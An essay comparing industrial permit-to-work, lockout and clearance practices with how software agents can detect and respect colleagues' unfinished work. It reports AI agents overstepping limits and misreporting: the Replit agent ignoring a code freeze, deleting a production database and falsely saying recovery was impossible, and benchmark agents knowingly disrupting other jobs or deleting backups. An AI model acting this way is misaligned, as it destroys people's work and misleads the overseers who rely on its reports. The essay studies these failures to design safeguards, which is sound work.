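### How often permit systems fail

HSE's figures come from *Dangerous Maintenance*, its 1987 study of the chemical industry. According to Riley and Weyman's *A Survey of Permit-to-Work Systems and Forms* (1995), maintenance accounted for 30% of reported incidents, and inadequate or missing permit systems played a part in over 20% of those, or at least 6% of all reported incidents. *Permit-to-work systems* (1998), a notice in the journal Pigment & Resin Technology about an HSE leaflet, states that maintenance accounts for a third of accidents and that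 the lack of adequate permit systems is the largest single cause.

These figures are old, and they count incidents rather than jobs, so they don't show how much safer a good permit makes a job. They also combine different failures. They could include both an accident where a fitter lacked the right gloves and one where an operator started a half-dismantled pump, but only the second has much to do with checking a register.

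Riley and Weyman's study is closer to the third party's problem. They visited 19 chemical companies with fewer than 250 workers each and interviewed 50 fitters, supervisors and managers. In 70% of responses, the permit did not deal with interactions between jobs. Some permits gave a location such as "east side of building B", or described the job only as maintenance work. Seventeen of the companies had a hand-back step on the form, but workers often ignored it. Some fitters went home with the permit in their pocket, so anyone who then checked the rack would have found no permit for that job, open or cancelled.

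Scott reports that HSE inspectors visited 137 factories in 1991 and 1992 and found that more than 60% were not auditing their permit systems effectively. Twenty years later, Barrett and Scott still found sites that filed suspended permits with completed ones, so someone could mistake an unfinished job for a finished one. Cross-references between permits and other documents were far from universal. Barrett and Scott's surveyors could usually look at only one or two jobs per visit, so they saw more of the paperwork than of how people used it.

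Riley and Weyman warn that the obvious remedy, requiring a permit for everything, brings the system into disrepute because people come to see it as an obstruction. Five of the companies they studied required permits even for changing a light bulb. Scott adds that issuing so many permits leaves the issuer too little time for the dangerous jobs. Digital registers have the same trade-off. If a team needs a ticket for every trivial edit, people will start to open tickets after making the edit, or close them in batches without checking them, and the register will become less informative despite having more entries.

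### Electronic permits

Some of the faults at Piper Alpha came from keeping permits on paper. A paper permit can be in only one place and filed in only one order, whereas a database can list the same permit by equipment, location and trade, and show it in the control room and the safety office at once. A database also helps with legibility, which 38% of Riley and Weyman's respondents considered a problem with handwritten permits.

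Iliffe, Chung and Kletz, in *More Effective Permit-to-Work Systems*, argue that computerised permits are clearer and more flexible, and make activities easier to coordinate. Their program also compares the job, equipment and chemicals named on a permit with a database of past incidents, and alerts the user to similar ones. With a similar database, an agent about to restart a server could learn that the last restart corrupted a queue.

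Barrett and Scott are more cautious. They agree that a well-designed system may help with planning and make permit information easier to get, but they point out that it is hard to control how many copies exist and who has them. A crew could be following a printout that no longer matches the screen. When Barrett and Scott wrote in 2012, surprisingly few companies had switched to electronic permits, even at new plants. HSE advises companies to assess the risks of the changeover itself and to train people in the permit process as well as the software.

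Software would have done less to prevent the other half of the problem at Piper Alpha. It can block the suspension of a permit until someone ticks a box to confirm the inspection, but it can't verify that the person went to look. Barrett and Scott already suspected that people filled in paper forms with a tick-box mentality, and a mandatory field could easily encourage it. Their judgement also rests on what surveyors observed, not on accident rates under the two kinds of system. It seems reasonable to expect electronic permits to be easier to find than paper ones, but it is much less clear whether they are more often accurate.

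An agent can't walk over to a board and read it, so it can find out about a paper permit only if someone enters the permit in a system the agent can query.

### What a register must do for an agent

Each of the main faults at Piper Alpha suggests a requirement for such a system.

The register should index work by the affected database, server or file, and record that resource's permanent identifier in a separate field. An index by team or project can separate entries about the same resource. If the identifier appears only in a free-text description, an agent that searches for it will miss every entry that says "the billing database" instead.

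Suspended work has to count as open, so a query for open work should return every job from first preparation to final confirmation, whatever its status is called. An agent learns very little from "on hold", so the entry for a suspended job should also describe the condition of the resource and which actions would do harm, for example "Half the tables converted; do not restart the application until the rest are done".

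Related resources need to be linked, and people can't be relied on to do this by hand. The platform often already records the connections, such as which storage a database uses and which services connect to it. The agent should search the register for everything in *C*, the set of objects that a command would change, and for the objects directly connected to them in either direction. Following one link would have been enough to get from pump A to its relief valve. Searching further soon becomes useless, because in many companies almost everything connects to the same login service, and the agent would find connected open work for almost every change.

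An agent should also be able to check all open work with a single query. The records can stay in several systems, provided that the query reaches all of them and reports any that did not respond, because a failed query can look like an empty result. Many ticket systems return only the entries that the querying account has permission to see, so an agent with narrow access could receive an empty list from a queue full of open jobs.

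Finally, someone has to know how much of the work the register contains. Suppose that there is a probability *p* that a person has unfinished work on the target, and that a search would find a fraction *k* of such work. If the search finds nothing, the probability that there is unfinished work after all is

*p*(1 − *k*) / (1 − *pk*).

With *p* at 10%, an empty result from a register that covers 95% of the work reduces the risk to about 0.6%. If the register covers only half of the work, the risk is still about 5%, so the agent has learned little. These values are illustrative, but a team can estimate *k* by sampling last month's changes from the system's logs and checking what share had a register entry while they were in progress. The estimate will probably be too high, because the logs omit work that had not yet changed anything, such as an unsaved edit.

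Stale entries also cause problems. The Safety Centre suggests that sites track the share of permits left open longer than a set number of days and the share not correctly cancelled. A software team can do the same with its tickets. If most of the entries that block an agent are for work that finished long ago, its users will soon tell it to ignore them.

### Tickets, calendars, pull requests and incident channels

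Software teams rarely have a single register. They have several partial ones, each built for another purpose, and the example from the first section shows the gaps. An engineer stopped converting a database at six in the evening with half the tables done. Suppose that at midnight an agent is about to restart the application that uses this database. The application worked during the conversion because it still had the old table layout in memory, but after a restart it will fail on the converted tables.

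The engineer has a ticket, but any one of three details could hide it from the agent. It is in the data team's queue, and the agent is working for the application team. Its title, "Finish billing clean-up", names neither the database nor the application. At six the engineer changed its status to "on hold", and the agent is searching for tickets "in progress". Tickets describe tasks and who is responsible for them, so they are good for finding the person to ask. They are less reliable about the current condition of a system, because people sometimes forget to update them.

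The conversion was also in the change calendar, which lists planned changes and their times, with an entry from four to six. At midnight the calendar shows a change that ended six hours ago, because entries end at their scheduled time whether or not anyone has confirmed that the work is complete. Assuming from this that the work is finished is the same mistake as treating an expired permit as a cancelled one. Calendars also tend to miss emergency work, which people may add afterwards or not at all. Riley and Weyman saw the equivalent on plants, where permits were sometimes completed after work had started. Still, an agent that checks recent entries as well as current ones would at least learn that someone had planned to work on this database today, and could ask whether they had finished.

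A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project's shared code, usually after a colleague has reviewed them. It lists the exact files it would change, so for code it meets the first requirement better than a ticket does. An open pull request shows that somebody wants to change the code, but it doesn't show what is happening on the live system. Merging closes the pull request, and the rollout may begin only then. A colleague approved and merged the pull request for the engineer's conversion script the day before, so it is now closed, although the script has run on only half the tables. Pull requests also don't show work that a developer has not yet pushed from a laptop, or settings that someone changed by hand in a cloud provider's web console.

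Incident channels are chat rooms that a team opens when something breaks. They are often the most current record, because people type into them while they work. The conversion has no such channel, since nothing has gone wrong yet. Much of the important information in these channels is in passing remarks, and teams often archive a channel once the service is running again, even if a temporary measure is still in place. Suppose an engineer switches off a nightly clean-up job during an incident to preserve log files for the investigation. Two days later the incident is closed, the job is still off, and the reason is in an archived chat. If an agent finds the job disabled and turns it back on, the job will delete those files.

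All four records in the database example are true. The ticket is on hold, the calendar window is over, somebody merged the pull request, and there is no incident. An agent that searches each system only for active entries will find none.

| Register | Usual index | How an entry ends | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Team, project or person | Someone changes the status | Paused work under another status; resources named only in free text |
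| Change calendar | Date and time | The planned time runs out | Jobs that overrun; emergency changes |
| Pull requests | Code project and file | Someone merges or closes it | Changes in rollout; work on laptops; manual changes to live systems |
| Incident channels | Incident | The team closes or archives the channel | Temporary measures left in place |

### How the agent should search

The agent can do much better in this example without new software. It starts with the identifiers of the application and everything directly connected to it, including the database. It also collects the names people use for each of them in documentation and old tickets, because "billing" is the only word the engineer's ticket has in common with the system.

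It then searches all four registers for every entry that mentions any of these names and that nobody has confirmed as complete, including entries on hold, blocked or waiting. It also looks for entries that ended in the last few days. The right period depends on how long jobs usually take, but it should at least include the previous working day and, on a Monday, the weekend. This time the search finds the ticket, the calendar entry and the merged pull request.

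These three might not mean much separately, but the agent can connect them by comparing names and times. The same engineer wrote the script, booked the window and put the ticket on hold when the window ended. If the job had been finished, the engineer would more likely have closed the ticket. The agent should read the ticket's comments to find out how far the work got, and ask the engineer if that isn't recorded there. It should not close or tidy up the ticket itself, however old it looks, for the same reason that a passing operator should not cancel a fitter's permit.

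The agent also needs to record which registers it searched, when, with which names, and whether each one responded. A person who has to approve the restart needs more than "No open work found." It would be more useful for the agent to report that the ticket system and the calendar returned no matching entries at 00.05, that its account can't read the data team's queue, and that nobody has measured how many database changes get a ticket. The person can then see that the agent could not search the queue most likely to contain the job.

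## Looking for work that nobody registered

An empty register shows only that nobody has recorded open work on the target. People never write up some emergency repairs and small edits, and other jobs can't appear in the register because the company never included them in the system. Plant workers therefore also look directly for people and unfinished work before they start a machine. An agent can similarly look for traces of unrecorded work.

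### How plants look

The simplest method is to walk to the equipment and look. OSHA's lockout rule requires a check of the work area before workers remove their locks and restore power, to make sure the machine is intact and everyone is clear of it. Someone on site can spot a ladder, an open hatch or a person, but only where they can see and only at that moment.

A head count helps account for people who are out of sight. For the more dangerous confined spaces, such as many tanks, OSHA requires an attendant to stay outside and keep an accurate count of who is inside. The count can be wrong if the attendant can't see every entrance.

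Instruments show the condition of the equipment even when nobody is near it, so they are the best of these methods for finding paused work, provided they measure the right thing. The control room can also call the area by radio or intercom. A call is quick and may reach someone nobody had thought of, but only if that person can hear it and answer.

### Closed valves at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped in Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so emergency pumps started automatically to keep them supplied. An operator saw that these pumps were running but did not notice two lights showing that a valve was closed on each of the two emergency lines. The closed valves stopped the water from getting through.

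This account comes from *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the commission that President Carter appointed under John Kemeny. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the two lights, and the commission could not explain why the operator missed the other. Eight minutes into the accident, an operator scanned the panel, found both valves closed and opened them.

Staff had closed the valves two days earlier to test the emergency pumps. The Commission considered it likely that they forgot to reopen them, which popular accounts often state as fact. It also thought that operators might have closed the valves by mistake in the first moments of the accident, or that someone might have closed them from a control point elsewhere. It found that the company did not properly verify that staff carried out such tests correctly.

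The Commission concluded that the eight minutes without water did not significantly affect the outcome, though they added to the operators' confusion. The serious damage occurred because a different valve, a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system, stuck open for more than two hours. Its light showed only that the power holding it open had gone off, but the operators thought this meant the valve had closed.

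If the test crew did leave the emergency valves closed, their job sat unfinished for two days with nobody there. Detecting it required looking at the valves or their indicator lights, because a head count or a call to the area would have found no one.

The accident also shows how an accurate reading can mislead. The emergency pumps were running, but the operators needed to know whether water was reaching the steam generators. Similarly, a cloud console can list a job as "stopped" because somebody sent the stop command, even though part of the job is still writing to disk. An agent should measure the effect where it can, for example by checking whether the files are still growing.

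A silenced alert is the digital equivalent of the tag. Teams often silence alerts during maintenance, and if they forget to restore them, they can miss a later problem. An agent should treat a silenced or missing indicator as unread.

### A worker inside an oven at Bumble Bee Foods

The next case comes from a food plant. It belongs here because the hidden work was a person.

Before dawn on 11 October 2012, Jose Melena was loading cans of tuna into an oven, a steam pressure cooker about 35 feet long, at the Bumble Bee Foods plant in Santa Fe Springs, California. According to the state workplace safety regulator's findings, summarised in LAist's *How A Bumble Bee Foods Employee Got Cooked To Death*, Melena went inside to make a repair or adjust a chain and left his pallet jack, a hand truck for heavy loads, outside. A colleague found the jack, assumed Melena was in the restroom, and loaded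 the oven. Melena was trapped behind 12,000 pounds of tuna when the oven started.

The supervisor asked the colleague why he was using Melena's jack, then started asking whether anyone had seen Melena. Staff called him on the intercom and searched for an hour and a half. His car was still in the parking lot. A boiler operator eventually suggested checking the last oven they had loaded. After it had cooled for 30 minutes, they found his body inside.

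In *FACE Investigation Documents Factors Contributing to a Worker's Death Inside Pressure Cooker*, Harrison and Styles report that the supervisor saw the pallet jack and loaded carts in front of the oven when he came to check on progress. So at least one person, and perhaps two, saw them and did not recognise them as a sign of danger.

The oven was worth checking even though a restroom break was probably the most likely explanation for an unattended pallet jack. Looking inside would have taken about a minute, and starting the oven with someone in it could not be undone. An agent that finds a session idle for three hours will tend to conclude that the user forgot to log out, and will usually be right. It should still look for signs of a paused job, such as an open transaction or a half-written file.

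A permit board would not have helped, because the company had never identified its ten ovens as spaces that required an entry permit. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Bumble Bee Foods* adds that there was no lockout procedure for a person inside and no spotter to keep watch. A head count before the oven started might have saved the worker, because he had arrived and not left, so he had to be somewhere on the site.

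In 2015 the company agreed to pay $6 million, half of it to replace the ovens with automated ones that nobody has to enter, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's *Bumble Bee Foods to Pay State's Largest Known Workplace Violations Settlement* (2015). The company also had to install cameras at its ovens. The new ovens are the better protection because they don't depend on anyone remembering to look. An agent has a similar advantage when it works on a separate copy that no person uses.

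### Traces an agent can inspect

An agent can look for unregistered work by running read-only queries. The queries below are mostly for Linux, the PostgreSQL database and Git, but most systems have something comparable.

| Trace | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-in sessions | Which accounts are connected, since when, and often how long they have been idle | Work whose owner has logged out; many people working through a web console |
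| Running processes | The account, start time and command of each program | Who is behind a shared account; steps that a person still has to do by hand |
| Database connections | The database user, the client program and whether a transaction is open | Who is behind an application's shared connections; a job paused between transactions |
| Uncommitted or recently modified files | Saved edits that nobody has committed; when a file last changed | Unsaved edits; copies on other machines; whether the work is finished |
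| Editor presence | Who has a document open, sometimes on which machine | People whose editor leaves no marker; whether the person is still working |
| Recent commands | What somebody did and in what order | What they meant to do next |

An open transaction is one of the stronger signs of unregistered work. PostgreSQL marks a connection "idle in transaction" when its user has started a transaction, has not committed it or rolled it back, and is not currently running a query. The user may only have been reading data, but may also have made changes that would be lost if the agent closed the connection.

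Session lists can miss ongoing work. Programs such as tmux keep a terminal session alive after its user disconnects, so the person can disappear from the list while their job is still running.

Modification times can produce both false positives and false negatives. When Git checks out a version of a project, it stamps the files it writes with the current time, so a folder that nobody has edited can look recently edited. An unsaved edit doesn't change the modification time on the disk.

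Some editors, including Vim and LibreOffice, normally create a file beside an open document to identify the user editing it. This file can remain after a crash. Visual Studio Code, which is very popular with programmers, creates no such file, so an agent can infer little from the absence of one unless it knows which editors the team uses.

The commands of someone who is still working are the most likely to be missing from command histories, because Bash, the usual Linux command shell, by default saves a session's commands to the history file only when the session ends. Audit logs on servers and cloud platforms are better, though their entries may arrive several minutes late.

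Suppose again that an engineer leaves a database half converted at six in the evening, but this time there is no ticket, calendar entry or pull request. At midnight only the application is connected to the database, so an agent that looks only for people will find nobody.

But half the tables have the new layout and half have the old one. The conversion script in the project folder changed at 17.40. If the database logs table changes, its log contains a series of them from the engineer's account, ending just before six. So the agent should inspect the condition of the target as well as check who is connected to it. A mixture of two formats, a scheduled job that someone has switched off, or a table called "customers_old" that appeared yesterday is worth asking about.

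### Whether agents notice

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, the most common fault was failing to read, or misreading, something the agent needed to inspect before acting. This happened in 22% to 33% of code-generation cases, up to 67.5% of file-management cases, and up to 98.5% of cases that involved operating the system.

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on something closer to hidden work. Each of the 268 cases starts one job in a sandbox, then gives an agent a task that needs the same resource, such as a network port, GPU memory or a meeting room. The agent has enough privileges to stop the first job but no information about whether it may. Across 17 models, agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its task and the other job failed its health check.

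Most of these conflicts are easy to notice because the first job interferes with the second. The category closest to a colleague's unregistered edits is the one in which the agent can overwrite shared state without getting an error. In that category, agents completed their task in a way that harmed the other job in 54.3% of runs. Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, so the rates do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. But every first job in the benchmark was active when the agent started, and a person's paused work would probably be harder to recognise.

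Agents that recognised the conflict still deliberately interfered with the other job in 68.5% of runs, compared with 36.1% of runs where they had not recognised it. It is difficult to stop a job on purpose without noticing it first, so this difference does not show that looking makes agents more dangerous. But an agent could kill the processes it finds, so it needs a rule for what to do when it finds one that belongs to someone else.

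One of the experiments added an instruction that the container was shared and that the agent should avoid affecting existing work. The instruction reduced the damage somewhat but raised the recognition rate by only about one percentage point. Requiring the agent to run a list of queries would probably work better than reminding it to be careful.

Agents can also mistake traces of work for rubbish. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research tasks, describes an agent that noticed duplicate Python processes and tried to clean up. One of its commands was written to kill every Python process on the system, including its own. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studied how the wording of harmless requests can lead agents to do damage. A group of 100 wordings (22.9% of the total) stressed a clean or tidy result, and agents given such requests treated backups and saved state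 as clutter. Before a cleanup, an agent should have a positive reason to believe that each item is finished with, beyond the fact that it looks untidy.

The agent also cannot rely on noticing the damage afterwards. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 file incidents and exploits. In 68% of the reports that included the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People are more likely to report bad incidents than harmless ones, so the share may be lower across all incidents.

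### Access and privacy

An agent can find only the traces that its account can read. If it runs in a container with its own process namespace, a list of running processes normally shows only those inside the container. PostgreSQL hides much of the detail about other users' sessions, including query text, from ordinary accounts. Schmalbach, a software developer, points out that an agent running under its own identity and in its own namespace may be able to kill very few processes. This protects nearby processes, but if the agent is about to change a shared disk or a remote database from inside that container, its short process list is no evidence that nobody else is using the disk or database.

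Agents should not always get more access to traces, because traces record what colleagues do all day. Command histories sometimes contain passwords, drafts may be private, and a log of idle times can easily become a record of how hard people work. The European Union's data protection law limits the use of personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. Here the agent needs to know only whether someone has unfinished work on one object and how to reach that person.

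An agent looking for unregistered work should start with the account name, the object and the time. It should open a file only if those details don't show whether someone is working and it has permission. It does not need to read private messages, and it should keep the results only as long as the change and any later review require. Staff should know that it makes these checks. Finding a credential that would let it see more, as the PocketOS agent found a token, does not give the agent permission to use it.

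A team can also put a small service between the agent and the traces. The service has wide read access, but for a given object it returns only whether there are signs of work, how recent they are, and whom to contact. It should also list any sources it could not reach. The agent then gets a more complete answer than its own permissions would allow, without seeing anyone's files.

### The chance of missing someone

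Suppose an agent plans 1,000 changes, and for 100 of them somebody has unfinished work on the target. The register catches 80% of these jobs and misses 20. If the traces catch 70% of jobs, independently of the register, they find 14 of those 20, leaving 6 undetected.

Suppose also that neither check finds signs of work on a free target. All 900 free targets then pass both checks, along with the 6 that are in use. The chance that a target is in use after two clear checks is 6 in 906, or about 0.7%.

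Now suppose that the traces reveal only work that the register has already caught. All 20 of the register's misses get through, so the risk is 20 in 920, or about 2.2%, the same as after checking the register alone. Looking for traces has not reduced the risk, even though they catch 70% of all work.

The earlier formula for a register alone needs only one addition. With *p* and *k* as before, and *t* for the share of the register's misses that the traces catch, the remaining chance is

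*p*(1 − *k*)(1 − *t*) / [*p*(1 − *k*)(1 − *t*) + 1 − *p*].

| Share of the register's misses that the traces catch (*t*) | Targets in use among those that pass | Chance of unfinished work |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (independent) | 6 of 906 | 0.7% |
| 30% | 14 of 914 | 1.5% |
| None | 20 of 920 | 2.2% |

The inputs are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured them for real teams, though they are worth measuring. With the inputs in the first row, an agent that makes 200 changes a month, all to targets that passed both checks, would conflict with somebody's work about once a month. With those in the last row, it would do so about four times a month.

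The true figure probably lies between those rows. An engineer who goes home may put the ticket on hold and close the database connection at the same time, so searches for active tickets and connected users would both miss the work. Limited access can also hide work from more than one search, since an account that can't read the data team's queue probably can't see that team's processes either. Repeating a search with the same account and queries adds very little, even if a second agent does it. Adding a check that fails for a different reason is more useful. For example, an agent could look for half-converted tables, which would still be there if the ticket were missing and the engineer had gone home.

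A team can estimate *t* from past changes. It identifies the jobs that had no register entry while they were in progress and works out how many of them the agent's queries would have found at the time. It can also run a drill in which a colleague leaves a harmless job half done on a test system and tells nobody.

It is unrealistic to assume no false alarms, because forgotten sessions and old marker files are common. If half of the free targets had such leftovers, only 450 of them would pass, and the chance of unfinished work after two clear checks would rise to 6 in 456, or 1.3%. The bigger problem would be the 450 false alarms, which cause the same trouble as stale tickets.

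### Asking people

Some work leaves no entry or trace that the agent can read, so the agent can learn of it only by asking.

The agent should first ask the user who assigned the task, who is easy to reach and may be working on the same thing. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), a study of developers working with agents, describes a participant who edited the code while the agent was working on it. The agent duplicated part of the fix, and the participant had to reject its changes. But the user often doesn't know what colleagues have left open, so the agent should also ask whoever last changed the target, anyone whose account appears in the traces, and the owner. If the change could interrupt a service that other people depend on, the agent should also ask the person on call for that service.

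A message to the team's channel may reach someone the agent has not thought of. It works best alongside direct messages, because nobody in particular has to answer it.

The wording also matters, because "Is it OK to restart billing?" may get a quick yes from someone who doesn't know what the restart will do. In the database example, the agent could write: "I plan to restart the billing application at 00.30, which will make it reload the table layout. You changed some of the billing tables this afternoon. Is that job finished, and would a restart break anything?" The engineer then knows the target, the action, the time and the reason for asking, and is less likely to give a one-word answer.

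*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes instructions that require an agent to check with the user before killing processes, overwriting uncommitted changes or modifying shared infrastructure. The stated reason is sensible: a pause does little harm, while losing work can do a great deal. But the agent can follow the rule about uncommitted changes only if it knows they exist, and the user who confirms may not be the person whose work is at risk.

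Reporting a conflict is also different from asking before acting. In *ClashBench*, the agent interfered before the user could decide in 65.6% of the runs in which it reported a conflict.

Silence is weak evidence that a target is unused, because the people with unfinished work may be the least able to reply. Melena could not answer the intercom, and an engineer who stopped work at six may be asleep at midnight. In the calculation above, 6 of the 906 targets that passed both checks were in use. If half of the people using those targets would answer within an hour during the working day, an hour of silence lowers the chance that a target is in use from 0.7% to about 0.3%. If only one in twenty would answer at midnight, the chance stays above 0.6%. An automatic out-of-office reply makes silence even weaker evidence, since it shows that the person probably hasn't read the question.

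A reply of "not me" rules out only the person who sent it. The agent should record whom it asked, when, and what each person answered, and mark anyone who hasn't replied as unanswered.

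## Honouring other people's locks and placing one's own

A lock is a clearer sign of unfinished work than an idle session or a half-written file, because somebody put it there on purpose. An agent should leave other people's locks alone and place its own so that nobody starts work in the middle of its change. Factories and power companies have detailed rules for both.

### The lockout sequence

The US lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, requires workers to take steps in a fixed order. The table compares OSHA's steps with those of an agent about to change the layout of a database table that a payment service depends on.

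| Step | On a machine | On the database |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | The employer or the worker tells affected employees that a lock is coming | The agent tells the service's owner and users when payments will stop |
| Prepare | The worker learns what energy the machine holds and how to control it | The agent lists every account that can write to the table |
| Shut down | The worker stops the machine in an orderly way | The agent lets running payments finish, then stops the service |
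| Isolate | The worker operates every device that cuts off energy | The agent withdraws write permission from every account except its own |
| Lock | The worker locks each device in the off position | The platform records who withdrew the permission and stops others from restoring it |
| Release stored energy | The worker drains, disconnects or restrains whatever could still move or discharge | The agent holds back queued payments and scheduled retries |
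| Verify | The worker confirms that the isolation has worked | The agent attempts a harmless write through each listed account and checks that the database refuses it |

OSHA counts a device as energy-isolating only if it physically blocks the energy, as a circuit breaker or a line valve does. Push buttons and selector switches do not qualify. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), the notice that introduced the rule, describes a man who was changing the paddles inside an asphalt mixer when a colleague, dusting the control room, knocked a switch. The mixer's door closed on the man's head and killed him. Nobody had cut the power to the switches or the air supply to the door.

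The "pause" button in a job scheduler is a push button in this sense, because it stops the payment service only until somebody presses it again or another program restarts the service. Withdrawing write permission is closer to isolation, because the database then rejects the write no matter who starts the service. OSHA may relax its distinction between push buttons and isolation. According to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026), the agency planned to propose an updated rule by November 2026 that would probably cover computer-based controls.

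Stored energy is easy to forget because the machine is already off. In one of OSHA's cases, two men switched off a press brake, but its flywheel was still turning ten minutes later. They lost control of a metal bar they had fitted to turn it by hand, and the bar flew across the workplace and killed a colleague. Queued payments can also arrive after the service has stopped, and the queue fills up again if customers keep paying. OSHA requires workers to keep verifying the isolation until the job is done if energy can build up again. The agent should keep checking the queue for the same reason.

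Verification catches locks that are in the wrong place. OSHA drew on a survey of 833 workers injured while servicing equipment, and in two of these accidents the equipment was locked. One lock was on the wrong power line, and in the other case somebody had spliced a second line into the wiring beyond the lock. An agent can make similar mistakes if it revokes write access on the wrong database or overlooks a second account that can still write.

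The rule also covers restarting the machine. Workers check the work area, clear away loose tools, take off their locks, and tell affected employees before anyone starts it. Similarly, the agent would check that every row has the new layout, delete its temporary scripts, restore the permissions, and tell the service's owner before payments resume.

### One lock for each worker

Every lock has to show who applied it. OSHA considers it essential that nobody else removes the lock except in an emergency, because the person who applied it is generally the one it protects.

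Having each worker lock every isolation point becomes impractical on large jobs. The chemical industry told OSHA that a major overhaul may involve a hundred or more isolation points and 25 or more workers, which would require 2,500 locks. With a group lock box, they need about 125. One set of locks goes on the isolation points, and the key to them goes into a box. Each worker then puts a personal lock on the box and removes it when they finish their part. Nobody can reach the key until the last personal lock is removed, so no single worker can restore power while others are still exposed.

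A hold on a shared database can work the same way, with a list of named holders that must be empty before normal access returns. A simple count of holders would be weaker, because a program that released its claim twice by mistake would cancel somebody else's.

Identifying who holds a lock is harder with agents. If ten sessions of an agent all sign in as "deploy-bot", a lock under that name doesn't show which session holds it, and another session may mistake it for its own. Each session needs its own identity, and the lock should also name the person responsible for that session.

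At a shift change, the incoming workers take control before the outgoing ones give it up. If the outgoing worker has to leave first, OSHA suggests replacing the lock with a tag marked to show that the lock is off but the machine is still without power. OSHA wants the incoming worker to verify this personally, rather than rely on the word of someone who has left, and then replace the tag with a lock.

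### An absent worker's lock

Workers sometimes go home with the key to a lock they have left in place. OSHA lets the employer have the lock removed if it has a written procedure, has trained people to follow it, and can show that the procedure is as safe as having the worker remove the lock. The employer must verify that the worker is not at the facility, make all reasonable efforts to tell the worker that the lock is gone, and ensure that the worker knows this before resuming work there.

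The last requirement still applies even if every phone call fails. A worker who comes back the next morning may remember locking the machine and reach into it without looking. Removing the lock safely therefore includes making sure its owner knows it is gone.

### Clearances in the power industry

A line crew may be many miles from the switches that could energise the line, so its members can't each put a lock on them. For power lines, OSHA has a separate rule, 29 CFR 1910.269, which gives a central role to the system operator, the person who controls the network's switches. Permission to work on a line is called a clearance, and a crew obtains and returns it as follows:

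1. One member of the crew, the employee in charge, asks the system operator to de-energise a particular section of line.
2. Workers open every switch through which a known source could feed that section. They disable the switches where the design allows it, and attach tags showing that people are at work.
3. They also tag automatic and remote controls that could close those switches again, and disable them where possible.
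4. The system operator grants the clearance. The crew tests the line for voltage and connects it to earth, so that it is safer if somebody energises it by mistake.
5. When the job is done, the employee in charge warns the crew, makes sure that everyone is clear and the earth connections are off, reports this to the system operator, and releases the clearance.

Only the employee who requested the clearance may release it, unless it has been formally transferred. Nobody may remove a tag before then. If several crews work on the same line, they can share one employee in charge or each follow the procedure separately, and the line stays dead until every crew has released its clearance. Crews that work independently without a system operator need separate tags.

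The arrangement depends on accurate communication. OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool* notes that utilities' switching procedures typically include confirming and verifying radio commands to remote crews.

In some power stations, a system operator may also place locks on behalf of workers who can't reach the isolation points. According to an OSHA letter published by the compliance company J. J. Keller, this exception covers only areas that workers physically can't reach, and employers may not use it to take control away from individual workers just because it is convenient.

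British electricity companies commonly combine safety documents with locks and keys. A senior authorised person issues a document, such as a permit to work, to the person in charge of the job. The keys to the isolation locks go into a key safe, and the person in charge keeps a key to that safe until they return the document. Unlocking the equipment therefore requires both cancelling the document and handing back a key.

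For software, step 3 is probably the most useful part of the American rule. Many platforms run programs that restart stopped services or undo manual changes, and an agent with the same powers is another automatic switch. An engineer who freezes a database needs a way to disable these programs, and the agent, where they are controlled. Telling the agent about the freeze is like putting a warning tag on a switch without locking it, because the agent can still act.

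### Tags and the Replit code freeze

A tag works only if people read it, understand it and obey it. OSHA requires companies to teach workers about these limits. If a device can be locked, OSHA allows a tag instead only if the employer can show that it protects workers as well as a lock would. That usually requires an extra physical safeguard, such as removing the valve handle or opening a second switch.

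In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He recovered it with Replit's rollback function.

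The agent later wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty query results. As with the PocketOS confession, that may not be the real reason, but it matters more that the command could run. Lemkin complained that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and reported that the agent broke it again soon afterwards. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, which still had a working connection to the production database.

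Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation of development and production databases. He also promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing the code. The separation is the better protection because it doesn't depend on how the agent interprets an instruction. Withdrawing the agent's write credentials during a freeze would protect systems in the same way.

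Agents should still obey tags, because many decisions, such as leaving a server alone until Thursday, will never be enforced by a technical lock. But a team can't rely on obedience alone, since the agents in *ClashBench* often interfered with a job even after recognising the conflict.

### How lockout fails

*Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2008) provides the most detailed evidence on deaths. It uses OSHA's summaries of 592 accidents that killed 624 people between 1984 and 1997.

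| What happened | Accidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attempted lockout | 348 | 58.8% |
| Probably nobody attempted lockout | 55 | 9.3% |
| A lockout attempt failed through human error | 31 | 5.2% |
| A mechanical failure defeated the precautions | 7 | 1.2% |
| The summary does not make it clear | 151 | 25.5% |

Excluding unclear cases, workers had definitely or probably not attempted lockout in 403 of 441 accidents (91%). In one typical accident, a supervisor started a ribbon blender from a remote panel while a worker was inside cleaning it. The supervisor could not see the worker from the panel and assumed a small safety switch on the blender was open. An agent that starts a service through an API is in a similar position and might also trust a safeguard it has not checked.

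Bulzacchelli and colleagues conclude that lockout prevents deaths when people use it properly. That is plausible, but the table doesn't establish it, because nobody knows how many jobs workers did with and without locks. If they had locked out only a tenth of all jobs, we would expect about a tenth of the deaths to happen on locked machines even if lockout had no effect.

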